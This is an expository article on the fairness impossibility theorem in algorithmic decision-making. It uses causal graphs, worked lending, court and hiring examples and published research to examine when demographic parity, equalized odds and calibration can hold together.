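Equal base rates are not enough to satisfy all three criteria if the prediction depends on group. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Hamman and Dutta, 2024) gives the example of a firm that hires everyone from one group and no one from the other, although the same share of each group is qualified. Demographic parity and equalized odds fail completely. Calibration holds, but only because each decision occurs in a single group.

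In another of their examples, half of each group is qualified, and the firm hires the qualified people from one group and the unqualified people from the other. Base rates are equal and demographic parity holds, but equalized odds and calibration are violated as severely as possible. The same counts would arise if A and R were independent coin flips and a person were qualified (Y = 1) exactly when the two coins matched. Changing A would then reverse everyone's outcome, but as many people would gain as lose, so A would have no total effect on the distribution of Y. This failure of faithfulness shows that equal base rates do not prove that A has no effect on individual outcomes.

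### One model, with and without an effect on the outcome

Suppose a lender wants to predict who will repay a loan. Half of the applicants belong to group 1 (A=1), and half are careful with money (U=1), independently of group. Employers pay group 1 better, which makes repayment easier. The chance of repayment is

P(Y=1 | A, U) = 0.2 + 0.4U + 0.2A.

The lender can observe U and approves exactly the careful applicants, so R=U. The graph is

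A → Y ← U → R.

A is a root, and R is not one of its descendants. The lender approves 500 of the 1,000 applicants in each group. In group 0, 300 of the approved applicants repay, and 100 of the rejected applicants would repay if they borrowed elsewhere. In group 1, the numbers are 400 and 200. The last column of the table shows the result of deleting the arrow from A to Y, which means dropping the term 0.2A.

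| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Both groups, without A → Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of repayment | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share approved | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Repayment among approved | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Repayment among rejected | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

When the arrow is present, demographic parity holds but equalized odds and calibration fail. Removing it makes all three hold, although the lender's prediction is far from perfect. A is a root and the lender uses the same rule in both versions, which differ only in whether A affects repayment. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) constructs a fictitious world without such an effect and likewise identifies it as the equal-base-rate exception to the impossibility theorem.

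Equalized odds fails because it conditions on repayment, which is a collider on the only path from A to R. Among people who repay, those in group 0 did so without the advantage of better pay, so they are more likely to be careful than those in group 1. The lender therefore approves 75% of those who repay in group 0, compared with 67% in group 1. Calibration fails because conditioning on whether an applicant is careful does not block the arrow from A to Y, so group still helps to predict repayment.

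Could the lender do better with a different prediction? Hamman and Dutta's measures of unfairness make it possible to answer this for every prediction at once. They use mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. The gaps from demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration are I(A;R), I(A;R|Y) and I(A;Y|R). A standard identity, the chain rule, connects them:

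I(A;R) + I(A;Y|R) = I(A;Y) + I(A;R|Y).

Both sides equal the information that R and Y together carry about group, and Hamman and Dutta prove that all three gaps vanish exactly when this information is zero. I(A;Y) measures how much base rates differ. When A is a root, I(A;Y) depends only on A's effect on Y and the sizes of the groups, so the lender cannot change it by choosing another R. The gaps from demographic parity and calibration must therefore add up to at least I(A;Y), which is 0.029 bits in this model.

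| Prediction | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve careful applicants (R=U) | 0 | 0.006 | 0.035 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Perfect prediction (R=Y) | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact chance of repayment given A and U | 1 | 0.971 | 0 |

The numbers in bits are hard to translate into harm, but they show that the lender can move the unfairness from one criterion to another. Some predictions create far more unfairness than necessary, and none reduces it below the floor. Hamman and Dutta also prove that when demographic parity holds, the calibration gap is at least as large as the equalized odds gap. This is why approving careful applicants does so much worse on calibration.

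### Demographic parity as an intervention

In *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) use the equivalence of observing and setting A, but for the prediction instead of the outcome. They call a prediction population-fair if setting A to any value would not change the distribution of predictions. They prove in Proposition 1 that this is equivalent to demographic parity when A is a root.

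Since A is a root, the distribution of R after setting A=a equals the distribution of R in group a. If setting A never changes the distribution of R, every group must have the distribution of the whole population, which is demographic parity. Conversely, if all groups have the same distribution, setting A doesn't change it. Plečko and Meinshausen state this equivalence for yes/no predictions, but the argument also works for scores.

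Placing the protected attribute A at the root gives all three criteria a causal meaning. In the lending model, the lender would approve 75% of the people who repay if everyone belonged to group 0, and 67% if everyone belonged to group 1. These are also the rates in the actual groups, because when A is a root, conditioning on A=a and setting A=a give the same joint distribution of R and Y. Replacing "among people with A=a" with "if everyone had A=a" therefore leaves the gaps between groups and the conflicts between criteria unchanged.

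Plečko and Meinshausen use their result to build predictions that satisfy demographic parity. In their example, gender influences education and salary, and a bank wants to predict loan repayment. If a woman is more educated than 60% of women, their method replaces her education level with the level that exceeds that of 60% of men. It then finds the percentile of her salary among women with her original education level and replaces her salary with the one at the same percentile among men with her new level. Any classifier that uses only the converted features satisfies demographic parity, since those features are independent of gender.

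They also want to claim that each woman receives the prediction she would have received as a man. This requires assuming that she would have kept her rank, which they acknowledge no data can verify. If the assumption is false, the method still achieves demographic parity, but the claim about individual women does not hold.

### Is counterfactual fairness basically demographic parity?

A dispute over counterfactual fairness also centers on the gap between claims about distributions and claims about individuals. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are essentially equivalent. Silva (2024), one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

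Both sides accept that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simple case where A is a root. Counterfactual fairness requires each person in group a to have the same chance of receiving prediction r as they would have had in group a′. Averaged over the group, this means that P(R=r | A=a) equals the share of group a that would have received r had they belonged to a′. Because A is a root, the unobserved background factors have the same distribution in both groups, so that share equals P(R=r | A=a′). Therefore P(R=r | A=a) equals P(R=r | A=a′), which is demographic parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) contains a separate proof of the same implication for models without confounding.

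Counterfactual fairness therefore cannot reconcile the three criteria when A is a root, there is no selection and base rates differ. Under these conditions, a counterfactually fair prediction satisfies demographic parity, so by the impossibility proofs it must fail calibration. For a yes/no outcome, it must also fail equalized odds unless it is unrelated to the outcome. For example, the prediction of the lender who approves careful applicants is counterfactually fair because it depends only on a trait that group does not influence, but this does not help it meet the other two criteria.

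Counterfactual fairness also inherits a weakness of demographic parity. In the Berkeley graduate admissions data, women often applied to departments with low admission rates, which lowered their overall chance of admission. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* notes that demographic parity is subject to Simpson's paradox here, in which a pattern in the totals can disappear or reverse within departments. If sex is a root, unequal overall admission rates also violate counterfactual fairness, even if every department treats men and women alike.

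But the implication provides a test, because a prediction that violates demographic parity is not counterfactually fair under any model in which A is a root and there is no selection. Rosenblatt and Witter ran this test on two methods that Kusner and colleagues had proposed for predicting law students' first-year grades from race, sex, college grades and admission test scores. One method infers a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, and its predictions did not differ detectably between groups defined by race and sex (p = 0.95). The other uses the part of each student's grades and scores that race and sex do not explain, and its predictions differed clearly between groups (p < 0.001).

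The failure suggests that the causal model behind the second method is wrong to assume that the unexplained parts are independent of race and sex. Silva similarly argues that it is meaningless to call an algorithm counterfactually fair if its causal model is wrong. Kusner and colleagues had themselves noted that a model of this kind implies demographic parity and that data can refute it.

Estimating a hidden variable can violate demographic parity and counterfactual fairness even when the causal model is right. Suppose the lender cannot observe carefulness and has to estimate it from bank records, which reveal it perfectly in group 0 and not at all in group 1. The estimates are 0 or 1 in group 0 and 0.5 for everyone in group 1, so their distributions differ even though carefulness is equally common in both groups. The estimate is not counterfactually fair because a careful person would get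 1 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1. Kusner and colleagues avoid this problem in their result on demographic parity by requiring that A and the recorded features determine the background factors.

### Where the implication needs the root

If the protected attribute A has causes of its own, counterfactual fairness no longer implies demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a mother's race, which influences her child's race. The mother's race is not a descendant of the child's race in the graph, so a prediction based only on the mother's race is counterfactually fair with respect to the child's race. But suppose 90% of applicants in each group have a mother from the same group. If the lender approves only applicants whose mothers belong to group 1, it approves 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0.

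Kusner and colleagues recommend treating the mother's race as protected too. Silva insists that this is a value judgment, not part of the definition. Either way, the example shows that much of the link between the two criteria comes from assuming the protected attribute is at the root.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, divide a person's features into a part that A influences and a part that it does not. They state that, given faithfulness, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity if and only if no open path connects A to the part it does not influence. If A is a root, no such path exists in the full population, but selection can open one, so the equivalence still depends on how people entered the data.

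Anthis and Veitch's result is an equivalence, so demographic parity also implies counterfactual fairness. Silva denies this. The disagreement is about the theorem's assumption of faithfulness, which rules out predictions in which effects of A cancel. Such predictions are easy to construct, and adjusting scores by group until acceptance rates match can produce them. Anthis and Veitch suggest using tools for enforcing demographic parity to enforce counterfactual fairness, but those tools may achieve parity through the cancellation that faithfulness rules out.

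### Why demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness

Suppose the lender in the earlier model approves careful applicants from group 1 and careless applicants from group 0. It approves half of each group, so demographic parity holds. But every applicant would have received the opposite decision had they belonged to the other group, so counterfactual fairness fails for everyone, even though A is still a root.

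This lender is obviously perverse. Silva's counterexample uses a rule that many people would find reasonable. An admissions office measures how far each applicant's test score lies above or below the average of their own group, in standard deviations:

R = (X − μ_A)/σ_A.

The score R follows the same standard normal distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. Suppose an applicant in group 0 scored one standard deviation above the average, so R = 1. The score this person would have had in group 1 depends on the correlation ρ between the scores that the same person would get in the two groups. If ρ = 1, it would still be 1. If ρ = 0.5, it would be 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87. In general, an applicant with score R has a counterfactual score with mean ρR and variance 1 − ρ².

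Nobody takes the test as a member of both groups, so ρ cannot be estimated from the data. Silva adds that even an experiment could not detect it. The same rule can therefore be counterfactually fair under one value of ρ and not under another, even though both values fit the same data.

The assumptions in some causal models can ensure that demographic parity leads to counterfactual fairness. If X = A + U, with the same U for a person whatever their group, then ρ = 1. Among linear combinations of A and X, demographic parity then leaves only functions of X − A, which is U, and these are counterfactually fair. Plečko and Meinshausen's assumption that people keep their rank has the same effect. Silva objects that in such cases the result depends on the causal assumptions, and demographic parity alone would not have been enough.

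Rosenblatt and Witter reached the opposite conclusion in a theorem stating that any prediction satisfying demographic parity "can be modified" into a counterfactually fair one. They modify it by treating the prediction itself as the hidden variable U and defining a new predictor that returns U. Nothing in the model influences U, so changing A does not change U, and the new predictor is counterfactually fair. Silva considers this a confusion between a mathematical construct and a real cause. Applied to the perverse lender, the construction would treat approval as a trait that applicants keep when their group changes, when in fact the lender would have reversed the decision.

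Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they choose the causal model themselves. They cite Nilforoshan and colleagues, who showed that when the causal model is given, demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter therefore prove that some causal model makes a given prediction counterfactually fair. An applicant who wants to know whether they would have been treated differently needs the answer under the true model, and Silva is right on that question.

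Two methods can satisfy demographic parity by giving each group the same distribution of predictions, yet still treat individuals very differently. Rosenblatt and Witter showed this with the law school data by comparing how different methods ranked 40 Black men. Two simple methods, which shift each group's predictions to a common distribution, kept the order given by an unconstrained model. The method based on hidden knowledge also satisfied demographic parity but changed the order drastically. Rosenblatt and Witter found this surprising and argued for preserving the order within each group. Silva replies that we should expect unstable rankings in such noisy data, where even the ranking by a good prediction agrees poorly with the ranking by actual grades.

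### Can a correction variable combine the criteria?

Saravanakumar starts from the graph and tries both to prove the impossibility theorem again and to find a way around it. The paper mistakenly defines equalized odds as Y ⟂ A | R, which is calibration, and predictive parity as R ⟂ A | Y, which is equalized odds. The later arguments use the names correctly, so the mistake does not affect them.

The proof assumes that A and Y are dependent, which means unequal base rates, and that R and Y are dependent too. Saravanakumar then draws the graphs in which each criterion holds:

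- For demographic parity, A and R are connected only through a collider at Y. Conditioning on Y opens the path, so equalized odds fails, and conditioning on R does not separate A from Y, so calibration fails.
- For equalized odds, Y lies between A and R in a chain or a fork. The path is open until one conditions on Y, so demographic parity fails, and calibration fails because R does not lie between A and Y.
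- For calibration, R lies between A and Y. A and R are then dependent, so demographic parity fails, and conditioning on Y does not separate them, so equalized odds fails.

This helps explain why the criteria conflict, but it proves less than the arithmetic does. Inferring dependence from an open path requires assuming faithfulness, and the known exceptions violate that assumption. For example, if R is a perfect copy of Y, calibration holds because R determines Y, even though the graph A → Y → R suggests that it fails. In the earlier example with three kinds of offense, the effects canceled, so demographic parity held even though an open path connected race and the prediction. Saravanakumar briefly mentions that trivial exceptions exist, but the graphs do not show them.

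The proposed way around the theorem is a correction variable, C, which decides whether a person's prediction follows their recorded outcome. Saravanakumar defines C = A ⊕ U_C, where U_C is a random 0 or 1 and the symbol ⊕ means that C is 1 when A and U_C differ. The prediction is

R = g_classifier(Y) if C = 1, and R = g_fairness(A) if C = 0.

Saravanakumar claims that demographic parity and equalized odds can then both hold at once "conditioned on the correction", in the form R ⟂ A | C=0 and R ⟂ A | Y, C.

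Neither independence follows from the equation, because the prediction is a function of A when C = 0. For example, if g_fairness approves group 0 and rejects group 1, group completely determines the prediction among people with C = 0. Conditioning on Y as well does not remove this dependence, because the prediction does not depend on Y when C = 0. The claim R ⟂ A | Y, C holds only for people with C = 1, whose predictions depend on Y alone.

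The claims can be made true in two ways, but both make them trivial. If g_fairness gives everyone the same prediction, R no longer depends on A when C = 0, but the corrected part of the population receives a decision unrelated to group or outcome. If U_C always takes the same value, C reveals a person's group. Conditioning on C then means looking at one group at a time, and any prediction is independent of A within a single group.

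Even in the first case, the criteria hold only after conditioning on C. For example, suppose the base rates are 0.4 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1, the classifier is perfect, g_fairness approves everyone, and U_C = 1 with probability q. Then C = 1 with probability q in group 0 and 1 − q in group 1. The approval rates are 1 − 0.6q and 0.6 + 0.4q, respectively, and the false positive rates are 1 − q and q.

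| | Approved, group 0 | Approved, group 1 | False positive rate, group 0 | False positive rate, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The true positive rate is 1 in both groups throughout. Demographic parity requires q = 0.4 and equalized odds requires q = 0.5, so no value achieves both. Saravanakumar correctly describes q as a setting for trading one criterion against the other. Saravanakumar also accepts that calibration can never hold under this scheme and argues that it should not, because a fair classifier ought to depart from recorded outcomes that reflect past prejudice.

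## Does the conflict vanish against a different outcome or in a changed population?

If recorded outcomes reflect past prejudice, as Saravanakumar argues, one could instead check predictions against a corrected record or against the outcomes that would have occurred in a fairer world. A decision-maker could also try to change the population until the groups actually have the same outcomes. Each approach can make base rates equal, which is one of the exceptions the impossibility theorems allow, so the theorems still hold. The three approaches rest on very different assumptions, however.

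### When the record is wrong

Take the earlier lending model without the arrow from A to the outcome, and let it describe reoffending instead of repayment. Half the defendants in each group have unstable housing (U=1), and the chance of a new offense is P(Y*=1) = 0.2 + 0.4U. The court flags everyone with unstable housing. Police record half of the new offenses in group 0 and three quarters in group 1, and they never record an offense that did not happen. The graph is

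R ← U → Y* → Y ← A.

In each group of 1,000 people, the court flags 500, and 300 of them reoffend. Of the 500 it does not flag, 100 reoffend. In group 0, police record 150 of the flagged reoffenders and 50 of the unflagged reoffenders. In group 1, they record 225 and 75.

| | True outcome, both groups | Record, group 0 | Record, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Share flagged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
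| True positive rate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Outcome among flagged | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Outcome among unflagged | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

All three criteria hold against the true outcome, because its base rate is the same in both groups and the court's rule ignores group. Against the record, equalized odds and calibration fail. The false positive rate is higher in group 0, which police watch less closely, because 150 of its 350 apparent false positives are reoffenders whom police missed, compared with 75 of 275 in group 1. An auditor who trusted the record would wrongly conclude that the tool is harsher on group 0.

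The true positive rates stay the same because police miss flagged and unflagged reoffenders equally often within each group, so the recorded reoffenders are a random sample of all reoffenders in the group. If police watched flagged people more closely in only one group, the true positive rates would diverge too.

Errors in the other direction have the opposite effect. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) considers data in which some people in one group are wrongly labeled positive. Decision thresholds chosen on such data can still achieve demographic parity or equal false positive rates, but thresholds meant to equalize true positive rates do not. In the court example, suppose police record every offense but also wrongly record offenses for a quarter of the innocent people in group 1. The measured false positive rate stays at 0.33, while the measured true positive rate falls to 350/550, or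 0.64.

A tool trained on a faulty record can be perfectly calibrated against that record and still be unfair. In the original example, such a tool would give people with unstable housing a risk of 0.30 in group 0 and 0.45 in group 1, although 60% of them reoffend in each group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls errors in the recorded outcome "label bias" and describes them as perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Errors in the inputs are easier to handle. If a Black defendant is likely to have more drug arrests than a white defendant who sold drugs equally often, a model that uses race can learn to give those arrests less weight, but only if the outcomes it is trained on are correct.

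### What would show that the record is at fault?

The reconciliation depends on the assumption that A affects whether an offense is recorded but not whether it happens. Anthis and Veitch make the same assumption in an example where race influences whether police and prosecutors pursue a crime. The record alone cannot confirm this assumption. Suppose police record half of all offenses in both groups, and in group 1, 450 of the flagged people and 150 of the others reoffend. The recorded counts are the same as before, but the true base rates are now 0.40 in group 0 and 0.60 in group 1. The true false positive rates are 0.33 and 0.13, and 60% of flagged people reoffend in group 0, compared with 90% in group 1.

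Evidence has to come from outside the record. For example, a survey could ask people what offenses they had committed, whether or not police caught them. If 40% of each group reported a new offense, this would support the assumption of equal rates, whereas rates of 40% and 60% would count against it. The survey would mislead if one group were less willing to admit offenses. The answer may also depend on the crime. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, criminologists have found that arrests for violent crime, unlike drug arrests, may not suffer from substantial racial bias. The argument from a faulty record is therefore weaker for a tool that predicts violent crime than for one that predicts drug arrests.

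When the recording rates are unknown, an auditor can try a range of them and see which conclusions still hold. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) developed a method for this in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* and applied it to two criminal justice data sets. They found that even small biases in arrest records can call an audit's conclusions into question.

For COMPAS, the whole 12-point gap in rearrest rates could arise if police recorded reoffending by black defendants 1.31 times as often as reoffending by white defendants. For example, 60% of both groups might have reoffended, with police recording 86% of the black reoffenders and 66% of the white ones. But this would not reconcile the criteria for COMPAS. Demographic parity does not involve the outcome, so the 24-point gap in ratings would remain. If recording did not depend on the rating, the true positive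 rates would also stay at 72% and 52%. Measured against actual reoffending in this example, the false positive rates would be 39% for black defendants and 9% for white defendants. Among those rated higher risk, 73% of black defendants and 90% of white defendants would have reoffended, so Northpointe's defense would fail too. Even when true base rates are equal, a fair tool built from the faulty record may be inaccurate. Anthis and Veitch prove that, under certain kinds of selection, the counterfactually fair predictor that best fits the biased data is also the most accurate one for an unbiased population. They offer no such guarantee for mismeasured outcomes, because the result depends on how the errors arose.

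### Outcomes in an imagined fair world

Sometimes the record is accurate and the groups really differ. In the original lending model, group 1 repays more often because employers pay it better, and correcting the record would not change that. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2025), in *What is Fairness?*, propose judging decisions by a "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world, in which the protected attribute has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. They start from Aristotle's principle that fairness means treating equals equally and unequals unequally, and they count two people as equals if they would have been equal in the FiND world.

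Nobody can observe that world, so Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023), in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, approximate it by converting real data, a procedure they call warping. In their example, gender influences the size of the loan people ask for, their savings and their credit risk. Age also influences these variables, but gender does not influence age. Like Plečko and Meinshausen's method, warping replaces a woman's loan amount and savings with the values at the same percentiles among men, here men of her age. It then finds the percentile of her outcome among women with her age and original features, and replaces her outcome with the one at the same percentile among men with her age and converted features.

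The lender leaves men's data unchanged, trains a model on the converted data, and converts each new female applicant's data before making a prediction. Converting the features is enough for demographic parity, while converting the outcome equalizes the base rates, which makes equalized odds and calibration possible too.

In the lending model, converting group 0's outcomes to group 1's level raises the number of careful applicants who repay from 300 to 400, and the number of careless ones from 100 to 200. The method must treat 200 of the 600 people in group 0 who would default as if they had repaid. Ranking people by outcome cannot determine which 200, because everyone who defaults is tied. If the lender approves the careful applicants, 80% of approved and 40% of rejected applicants in both groups count as repaying after the conversion. The true positive rate is then 67% and the false positive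 rate 25% in both groups, so all three criteria hold for the converted outcomes. In reality, 60% of the approved applicants in group 0 repay.

In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann tested two conversion methods on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. The methods were the warping method above and fairadapt, a software package that implements Plečko and Meinshausen's method. Lenders had approved 68% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants. The table shows the gaps between the groups when the researchers trained and tested a model on each version of the data.

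| Gap in percentage points | Original data | fairadapt | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to get a loan | 19.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 16.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| False negative rate | 17.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Positive predictive value | 10.9 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The conversion removed most of each gap, but the last two columns compare predictions with converted outcomes. They therefore show that the conversion made the groups alike, as intended, not that the predictions were equally accurate for real applicants. The outcome is also the lender's decision rather than repayment, which the data do not record.

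In a simulation, the researchers could compare the converted data with a fair world they had built. All gaps were below 1.5 points in the fair world and below 4 points after conversion, compared with up to 22 points in the original data. For real data, they propose an indirect check, in which they train models on the original data under an increasingly strict demographic parity constraint and test them on the converted data. They consider the conversion successful if performance improves as the constraint tightens, as it does in the simulated fair world. Both methods passed this check on the mortgage data. But relabeling people at random until base rates matched would also break the link between race and outcome, so the check gives little assurance that a method has relabeled the right people.

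### The objection that real outcomes still differ

A lender who relies on the converted data expects 80% of careful applicants in group 0 to repay, but only 60% do. The lender loses money on those who default, and defaulting can harm them too. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) object more generally to justifying a policy by how closely it brings the real world to a perfectly just one. This reasoning can leave out how the injustice arose, who is responsible for correcting it, and the policy's actual effects. In the lending model, employers created the pay gap, and it isn't obvious that the right remedy is for the bank to treat applicants as if they had been paid equally.

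Bothmann and colleagues answer that real outcomes are the wrong standard because they contain the effects of discrimination. They appeal to substantive equality, a legal idea that requires decision-makers to actively reduce historical inequalities. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* therefore warns that better performance on the original data is not a reason to prefer those data. It defends equal base rates by presuming that the real differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection.

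If biased data collection caused the gap, the relabeled people did repay, and the conversion corrects a faulty record. If past discrimination caused it, they defaulted, and someone has to bear the loss. Substantive equality may be a good reason for society to bear it, but this is a claim about who owes what to whom, and the criteria's agreement in the fair world doesn't support it.

There is also more than one possible fair world. Bothmann and colleagues acknowledge that one could convert men to the level of women, or both to a level in between, and that all these choices are equally valid for removing the effect of gender. In their experiments, the choice mainly shifted everyone's predicted outcomes up or down. In the lending model, the overall repayment rate is 60% if the lender converts group 0 and 40% if it converts group 1. All three criteria hold either way, so the lender cannot use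 them to choose, even though the choice could determine how many people get loans.

A more modest use of the fair world avoids these difficulties. *Privilege Scores* (2025) measures privilege as the difference between a person's predictions in the real and fair worlds. A careful applicant in group 0 has a 60% predicted chance of repaying in the real world and 80% in the fair one. A lender could report this 20-point difference, or use it to decide who should get help, without treating 80% as the applicant's real chance of repaying.

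### Decisions that change the population

Decisions can also change real outcomes. If employers reward a skill, more people may learn it. Researchers call predictions performative when they influence what they predict. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* that an employer can use this influence to equalize base rates and so satisfy all three criteria in the long run.

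A simple model that they take from the economists Coate and Loury shows how this might work and why it can fail. Workers decide whether to become qualified, which has a different cost for each person. The employer pays a wage w and hires everyone whose test score exceeds a threshold. Becoming qualified raises a worker's chance of being hired from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, so it is worthwhile if

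cost ≤ w × (TPR − FPR).

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose costs are below this limit. Under equalized odds and equal wages, the limit is the same for both groups. Suppose the limit is 1, and costs follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Then 84% of the first group and 50% of the second become qualified. Base rates still differ, so calibration fails even though everyone has responded to the employer's rule.

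Somerstep and colleagues prove a similar result for workers who can raise their skill by any amount, at a cost that grows with the square of the increase. They assume that one group either starts with lower skills or has a higher cost of improving, but not both. The interview is equally informative for both groups, so equal error rates require the same hiring threshold. The employer can adjust only this threshold, and using the same one for both groups gives them the same incentives, which do not close the skill gap.

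### Why it helps to have several skills

In their positive result, the employer can adjust more. Each worker has a list of skills x and is productive with probability σ(β·x), where β contains the weight of each skill and σ converts any number into a probability. The employer hires a worker from group a with probability σ(θ_a·x), choosing separate weights θ_a for each group. Workers can improve some skills but not others. If improving a skill costs c_a/2 times the square of the increase, a worker gains most by raising each trainable skill by its hiring weight divided by c_a.

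For example, suppose two skills matter equally for productivity, workers can train only the first, and c_a is 1 in both groups. Skills vary independently around the group averages, with a variance of 1.

| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Average skills before training | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Hiring weights | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| Average skills after training | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
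| Average of β·x | 3 | 3 |
| Average of θ_a·x | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of training per worker | 0.5 | 2 |

The two scores β·x and θ_a·x also have the same variances and covariance in both groups. Productivity and hiring therefore have the same joint distribution in both groups, so all three criteria hold. The employer achieved this by rewarding the trainable skill more heavily in the group that started behind.

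Theorem 3.7 of the paper states when such weights exist. It assumes quadratic costs, normally distributed skills with the same spread in both groups, and a separate action for improving each trainable skill. The groups may differ in their average starting skills or in the cost of improving, but again not both. Apart from some special cases, there is then a family of suitable weights, which grows with the numbers of trainable and fixed skills. With too few skills, there may be none. The example above works with two skills only because of the numbers chosen. Somerstep and colleagues expect the result to hold more widely, and give a numerical example in which both starting skills and costs differ.

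The fixed skills matter because the employer can change their weights without changing how much anyone trains, and so can adjust the error rates separately from the base rates. A corollary extends the result to employers who see only noisy interview results for each skill.

People also have to respond by becoming more productive. If they only learn to do better in interviews, as in many models of strategic behavior, base rates stay the same and the conflict remains. The employer must know how workers will respond, which Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In their simulation, an algorithm given this information brought the violations close to zero on the training data, but some gaps remained among workers outside that data.

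Somerstep and colleagues describe the result as closing the skill gap while treating both groups fairly, but fair treatment here means equal rates. In the example, a worker who ends up with skills of 1 and 2 has a hiring score of 5 in one group and 4 in the other. The average worker in the disadvantaged group also spends four times as much on training. They hope their approach will be useful where unequal treatment is illegal, but weighting the same skills differently by group looks like what such laws forbid.

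### Equal statistics through unequal stakes

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, by the political scientists Penn and Patty, builds on this work but makes the unequal treatment explicit. They assume that costs will continue to differ between groups. Their decision-maker first equalizes the error rates by adding randomness to decisions, then adjusts how much a favorable decision is worth to each group (the stakes).

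People comply under the same condition as in the hiring model, with the stakes replacing the wage. If the true positive rate is 0.7 and the false positive rate is 0.2, they comply when their cost is below half the stakes. With average costs again 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, stakes of 2 and 4 respectively lead 84% of each group to comply. Base rates and error rates are then equal, so the two groups have identical tables of decisions and outcomes, and all three criteria hold. But the same decision is worth twice as much to members of the second group.

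Penn and Patty prove that their model always has stakes that equalize compliance between groups. The stakes must differ between groups if costs are higher throughout one group's distribution than the other's. If the distributions cross, equal stakes can work, but the result is not always desirable. In one of their examples, equal stakes raise compliance from 50% and 16% to 84% in both groups. In another, equal stakes can equalize compliance only by rewarding people for not complying, which lowers the rates from 50% and 84% to 16% in both groups. The three criteria hold equally well in both examples.

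The model applies only when people can anticipate the decision and change their behavior, as with tax compliance. It does not apply to past crimes or medical diagnoses.

### What happens along the way?

Base rates can change, but the theorem applies at every point in time. Some popular accounts nonetheless treat these results as a way past it. The blogger davidhoze, in *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem*, calls the theorem "fundamentally a snapshot" and compares the real world to a movie. In the two-skill example, however, the criteria conflict until workers have finished training, and they can all hold afterward only because base rates have become equal. Somerstep and colleagues study this final state, not the years before it.

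Simulations in *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) suggest that satisfying a fairness criterion today does not reliably produce a population in which the criteria no longer conflict. An automated lender required to equalize true positive rates did so early on, after which the requirement no longer constrained it and it behaved like a lender that sought only profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. A lender trained to equalize outcomes closed the wealth gap and kept two thirds of the maximum profit, while nearly everyone received loans. This supports targeting outcomes directly, although equal wealth does not guarantee the equal repayment rates that the three criteria would require.

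It can also be hard to tell whether base rates have become equal, because a lender sees repayment only for the applicants it approves. Suppose half of each group is careful, and in both groups 60% of careful applicants and 20% of careless ones repay. If the lender approves only careful applicants from group 0 but everyone from group 1, it observes repayment rates of 60% and 40%, although the true base rate is 40% in both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates the observed disparity from the true one over time and gives conditions that keep the true disparity below a chosen limit. The relationship between the two disparities is exact for two groups, but for more than two the paper gives only bounds.

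## Can the causal graph tell us which single criterion to use?

A causal graph can single out one of the three criteria only if we have already adopted another standard of fairness. Anthis and Veitch use counterfactual fairness, which they consider close to how American courts reason. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Georgia death penalty case, the Supreme Court held that a statistical disparity was not sufficient evidence of discrimination and required evidence that race had played a part.

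We cannot check counterfactual fairness directly, because nobody can observe the prediction a person would have received in another group. Anthis and Veitch find that the observable criterion that can substitute for it depends on how the data became distorted.

### Three distortions of the same data

Take again the court that flags everyone with unstable housing. Group does not influence housing, so the rule is counterfactually fair, and with complete and correct data all three criteria hold. Now leave the data on group 1 intact and distort the data on group 0 in one of three ways:

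- Faulty record: police record only half of the new offenses.
- Selection on the outcome: the data omit half of the people who did not reoffend.
- Selection on predictors: the data omit half of the people with stable housing.

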